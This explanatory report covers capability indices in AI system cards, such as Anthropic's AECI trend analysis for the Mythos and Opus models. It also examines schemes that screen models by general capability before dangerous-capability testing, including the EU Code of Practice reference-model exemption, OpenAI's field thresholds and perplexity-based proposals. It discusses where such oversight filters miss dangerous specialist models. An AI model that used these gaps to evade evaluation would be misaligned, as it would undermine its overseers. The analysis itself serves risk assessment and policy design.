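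Anthropic relied on judgement partly because its tests were no longer informative. It had previously used a set of automated research tasks to show that its models were well below the threshold, but Mythos Preview exceeded the best human performance on all of them. The remaining evidence was an index with wide error bars and opinions that were hard to verify. Anthropic said it was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

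External testers gave an early version of the model a machine-learning problem with an unpublished solution. It rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement those four. But the model judged the quality of its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions. The problem also provided quick, clear feedback, unlike much AI research.

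### The index in later system cards

Anthropic has continued to report the AECI. The table gives the values that it later published for Mythos Preview and the models that followed.

| Model | Date (2026) | AECI | 95% interval | Benchmarks used for the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 158.9 | 156.2 to 162.8 | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April | 154.1 | not given | 11 |
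| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 155.5 | not given | 11 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | 161.3 | 157.3 to 165.4 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 162.1 | 158.0 to 167.3 | 40 |

Small differences between these values mean little because Anthropic refits the index for each report and adds new tests, and the number of benchmarks behind a score has varied widely. It used 11 for Opus 4.8 and 25 for earlier launches. On those 11, Mythos Preview scored 158.3 instead of 158.9.

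Opus 4.7 scored only 1 point above the old trend. Zvi concludes in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it is a larger model. He and Anthropic agree that AI didn't cause the jump, but Anthropic attributes it to specific research advances. If size is the explanation, the jump should happen once and progress should then return to its old rate.

A single jump and a lasting acceleration look the same at first. Suppose the best score rises by 1 point a month, with a single jump of 5 points at the breakpoint. Two months after the breakpoint, the gain is 7 points and the slope ratio is 3.5. After a year, the gain is 17 points and the ratio has fallen to 1.4. If progress had instead accelerated to 3.5 points a month, the ratio would have stayed at 3.5.

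Mythos 5 was the first chance to see which of these had happened. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that the model is above the trend line that models followed before April, by about as much as Mythos Preview was. It is also on a line with the same slope that starts from Mythos Preview's higher score. Anthropic took this as evidence of a single jump and considered it inconsistent with gains that build on each other from one model to the next.

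The scores fit that reading well. Mythos 5 came out 63 days after Mythos Preview and scored 2.4 points higher, a rate of 13.8 points a year, which is almost exactly the old rate of 13.6. But the scores don't rule out an acceleration, because at twice the old rate Mythos 5 would have scored about 163.6, well within its published interval. In June, as in April, two months was too short a period to tell whether progress had accelerated.

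Anthropic nonetheless gave the index more weight in June than in April. It had treated the bend as something to explain when assessing Mythos Preview, but for Mythos 5 it cited the absence of a further bend as one of its main reasons for concluding that AI hadn't dramatically accelerated progress. Another was its internal measures of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own work, many of which it keeps private for competitive reasons. Everyday use remained the most significant factor overall.

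METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found the results consistent with a model roughly on trend. It couldn't use those tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities, and said that a more confident assessment would require more time, tests and information from Anthropic. Its view that the model was on trend also drew on a small amount of evidence Anthropic had shared privately, so the check was only partly independent.

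Opus 5 complicates the explanation based on size. It is the first model in the Opus line, which Anthropic sells as a tier below its Mythos models, to score above the old trend. If that trend continued at 13.6 points a year, Opus 5 was about 5 points above it, nearly as far as Mythos Preview was. Anthropic may have applied the same research advances to Opus 5 or trained it on outputs from a larger model, so its score doesn't show that AI has begun to speed up research. Anthropic saw no further change of slope but called the picture "not conclusive".

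Opus 5 also has the highest score in the table, but Anthropic left it out of the slope calculation because its lead over Mythos 5 was far smaller than the uncertainty. Leaving it out doesn't appear to have hidden an acceleration. Opus 5 scored only 0.8 points more than Mythos 5 and came out about six weeks later, which is a rate of roughly 6 or 7 points a year. Including it would probably have made the recent trend less steep.

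For Opus 5, Anthropic also looked at how much its own staff used the model. A large practical improvement should have led to a visible rise in use, but Anthropic found none. This check is useful because it doesn't depend on benchmarks, though outsiders can't see the data.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, Anthropic again rated the model well below its human researchers and engineers, and described the model's contribution to the speed of internal AI research as in line with current trends. This card placed the AECI after a test called CoBench and other measures of research acceleration, whereas the cards for Mythos 5 and Opus 5 had placed it before the internal measures.

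## General scores as a first filter before dangerous-capability tests

Anthropic uses its general index as a first check for one danger, a speedup of AI research. Testing for other dangers is slow and expensive too. The trial with biology beginners needed 153 people and eight weeks of laboratory work. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for complying with the AI Act, gives testers at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. Several schemes therefore use a cheaper general measure to decide which models to test, or how thoroughly to test them.

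### Two triggers and two tiers

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes such a scheme for the AI Act. It came out in October 2025 in the same Joint Research Centre series as the PC1 proposal, which Vanschoren co-wrote. Vanschoren starts from the observation that a model can score below the leaders on general benchmarks and still help someone carry out a nuclear attack or a cyberattack.

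Vanschoren therefore wants two triggers for classifying a general-purpose model as having systemic risk: high general capability and a harmful propensity, meaning a tendency to behave dangerously or to assist with dangerous requests. Safety benchmarks would measure the harmful propensity. Vanschoren recommends a "combination" of the two triggers, which leaves unclear whether one is enough, but also writes that safety benchmarks should identify dangerous models regardless of their general intelligence, which implies that one is enough.

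The study takes four risks from a draft of the Code of Practice, and the final Code kept all four. They are cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over a model. Testing every model for all of them would cost too much, so Vanschoren divides the work into two tiers:

1. Every general-purpose model takes a cheap set of general benchmarks, combined in much the same way as in the PC1 proposal, and quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. These could include simulated chats with users.
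2. Models above a minimum general score take more rigorous tests for specific risks. So do models meant for high-risk fields such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure, whatever their general score.

A model that scores below the minimum in the first tier and raises no red flags would generally skip the second tier. The study leaves the choice of minimum score to a group of experts.

The tiers weaken the second trigger, which relies on safety benchmarks to catch dangerous models with modest general scores, because those models usually wouldn't take the CBRN and cybersecurity tests. The exception for high-risk fields applies only if the developer designed or deployed the model for one, so it wouldn't cover a general assistant that happens to be excellent at virology.

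Vanschoren's verdict on existing safety benchmarks makes the order of the tests look odd as well.

| Risk | First tested in | State of the benchmarks, according to Vanschoren |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Tier 2 | Quite mature |
| CBRN weapons | Tier 2 | Several efforts under way |
| Harmful manipulation | Tier 1 | Early stages |
| Loss of control | Tier 1 | Early stages |

Every model would take the least developed tests, but only models with high enough general scores would take the most developed ones. Many cybersecurity benchmarks run automatically, so cost alone is a weak reason to limit all of them to high-scoring models.

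Vanschoren finds that safety benchmarks are immature and together cover too little. One survey lists 144 of them, but many test only something narrow, and many contain questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. There are few common standards. The main example for loss of control is METR's time horizon, which doesn't measure whether a model would resist control. The ECI predicts time horizons well, so this supposed safety measure mostly repeats the information in the general score.

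### Comparison with a reference model

The Code of Practice uses an earlier model as the standard instead of a minimum score. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk if three conditions hold:

- The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause that kind of harm.
- On relevant lightweight benchmarks of both general capability and capabilities specific to the risk, the new model's scores are "all lower than or equal to" those of the reference model, within a negligible margin of error.
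- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

The word "all" means that a model must meet the condition on every benchmark. But the developer may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk, so a model can score slightly higher on some benchmarks and still qualify.

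Without an allowance for error, a new model that is only as capable as the reference model would almost never pass. Suppose such a model takes ten benchmarks with independent errors. It has an even chance of scoring higher than the reference model on each one, so it scores higher on none of them only about once in 1,000 attempts. If the developer may ignore any lead of up to two standard errors, the model passes about 79 percent of the time. The Code also tells developers to include a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, which makes passing harder. It doesn't give a number for either the error allowance or the safety margin.

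A reference model must be a model the developer knows well, such as one of its own, so a company can't use a rival's closed model. The reference model must also have completed the Code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, and there must be no reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. OpenAI's o3, which did better than most virology experts on troubleshooting questions, was already on the market when the Code came out. If o3 serves as the reference model, a newer model's status means only that it adds little to the risk from o3, and that risk may not be small.

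The status lets the developer skip some of the most expensive work. The developer doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators to test for that risk, give outside researchers free access to the model after release to study the risk, or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip updating that report every six months. It still has to assess the model itself and justify the comparison to the EU's AI Office. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

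This is a better filter than a general score alone, because the comparison includes benchmarks for the risk in question. SB 1047's quick exemption also required lower scores on every benchmark, but it mentioned only benchmarks of general performance. However, the Code applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, so a specialist model that the AI Act never classifies as one isn't compared this way.

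The Code's exemption from its security commitment is looser. A developer doesn't have to protect a model against theft if the model's capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The Code doesn't say this must hold in every field. If "capabilities" means overall capability, a model with outstanding virology skills could be exempt because a downloadable model beats it on average.

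### Thresholds for each field

The large developers' frameworks set a separate danger threshold for each field, and the Code requires signatories to do the same for its four risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, has two levels in each of three fields.

| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
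| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of relevant weaknesses | Finds and exploits unknown weaknesses in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Does research better than any human scientist, or achieves a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

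A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. The table includes no general score, so weak results in law or mathematics can't offset dangerous biology skills.

General capability still affects which models OpenAI tests. The framework covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold for which OpenAI doesn't already have suitable safeguards. Examples include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, agents that substantially advance the capability frontier, and smaller updates with unexpectedly large gains. If OpenAI fine-tunes a model that was below the High level, the new version normally needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capability has increased significantly. Fine-tuning on virology papers could be such a reason, even though it might barely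 change the model's general benchmark scores.

Models covered by the framework take inexpensive automated tests in each field. If the results are high or unclear, OpenAI can order closer study by experts, including laboratory work. The automated tests are also a filter, but they measure the same field as the closer study, so a model that is strong in one field can't be missed at this stage just because its general scores are poor.

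For example, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that after internal coding and cybersecurity tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. After more tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had reached that level. By then, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds.

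OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. It covers models that count as frontier models under California's law or as having systemic risk under the AI Act, so training compute largely determines its scope. It has tiers for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none yet for manipulation. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing before release, whereas Vanschoren would screen every model for manipulation.

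Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set thresholds by field. Anthropic's cover CBRN weapons and automated AI research. Those in Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and loss of control. Both companies have used general progress to decide when to test models. In its first framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's policy in force in 2025 required a full assessment after a gain equivalent to a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and better elicitation.

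In late 2026, OpenAI proposed giving a general measure a larger role. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests basing shared capability thresholds for the whole industry on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before going past each threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

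Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower perplexity is better. If every $p_i$ is one eighth, the perplexity is 8, as if the model were guessing among eight equally likely tokens.

According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, which come from its internal code.

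Perplexity is also poor at detecting specialist models, because it averages over all the text. Suppose virology makes up 0.1 percent of the test text and a model's perplexity is 8 on all of it. If specialised training cuts its perplexity on virology to 4, its overall perplexity falls only to 7.994, so the other evaluations would have to detect the change.

### The filter's two errors

Suppose a regulator tests only models with a general score of at least 60. The table shows four made-up models.

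| Model | General score | Dangerous in biology? | Tested? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading generalist | 80 | Yes | Yes | Danger found |
| Strong generalist | 75 | No | Yes | Needless test |
| Virology specialist | 45 | Yes | No | Danger missed |
| Weak generalist | 40 | No | No | Money saved |

Running dangerous-capability tests on a model that turns out not to need them still provides evidence that the model is safe and may let it serve as a reference for later models, whereas failing to detect a dangerous model has no such benefit.

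With a lower minimum score, evaluators miss fewer dangerous models but run more needless tests. We can roughly estimate this trade-off from the correlation of 0.875 between general scores and knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Suppose both are normally distributed and the models of concern are the top tenth in biology.

| Share of models that the filter sends for testing | Share of the top tenth in biology that it misses |
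|---|---|
| Top 10% by general score | about 35% |
| Top 20% | about 12% |
| Top 50% | about 0.3% |

Even when the correlation is high, a strict filter misses many of the models it should catch, most of which score just below the minimum. A lenient filter works much better, but it requires testing half of all models. These figures also don't account for models deliberately trained in virology.

A filter saves money, which is one reason to accept some missed dangers. Suppose developers release 200 models a year and testing each one costs $500,000. If only the 20 that score high enough are tested, the bill falls from $100 million to $10 million. Vanschoren warns that excessive duties could stifle innovation, especially at small companies, and argues that low general capability would probably limit how much widespread harm a model could do. A weapons project requires planning, troubleshooting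 and many kinds of knowledge, so outstanding skill in one field may not be enough. Most small models also aren't unusually good at anything dangerous.

The main argument against exempting low-scoring models from dangerous-capability tests is that a single missed model could do enormous damage. If testing a dangerous specialist model would prevent an average of $1 billion in harm, a $500,000 test is worth its cost even if only one in 2,000 low-scoring models is dangerous. A user with expertise can also supply the planning and general knowledge that a specialist model lacks. Such models may also become more common, because fine-tuning an existing model is cheap and the exemption gives developers a reason to keep general scores low.

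There is little evidence on how often a general filter misses a dangerous specialist. Vanschoren argues that low-scoring models can be dangerous but names no examples and gives no count. The correlation of 0.875 was calculated from 26 chat models that weren't a sample of specialists. Claude Mythos Preview was further ahead in cybersecurity than in general capability, but its general score was so high that any sensible cutoff would have led to testing. The Evo models are narrow and have designed working viruses, though these infect only bacteria.

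A filter also prevents regulators from collecting the missing evidence, since nobody tests the models it excludes. If testers examined a random sample of low-scoring models and found no dangerous ones, they could be 95 percent confident that the share of dangerous models among all low-scoring models was below about three divided by the number tested. Showing that the share was below one in 2,000 would take about 6,000 tests without finding a dangerous model, which would cost $3 billion at the price above.

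Giving every model a short test in each dangerous field would be more practical. Multiple-choice questions like those in WMDP cost little to run and could flag a chatbot with unusual knowledge of virology, regardless of its general score. They wouldn't work for a model that reads and writes only DNA, which would need its own test.
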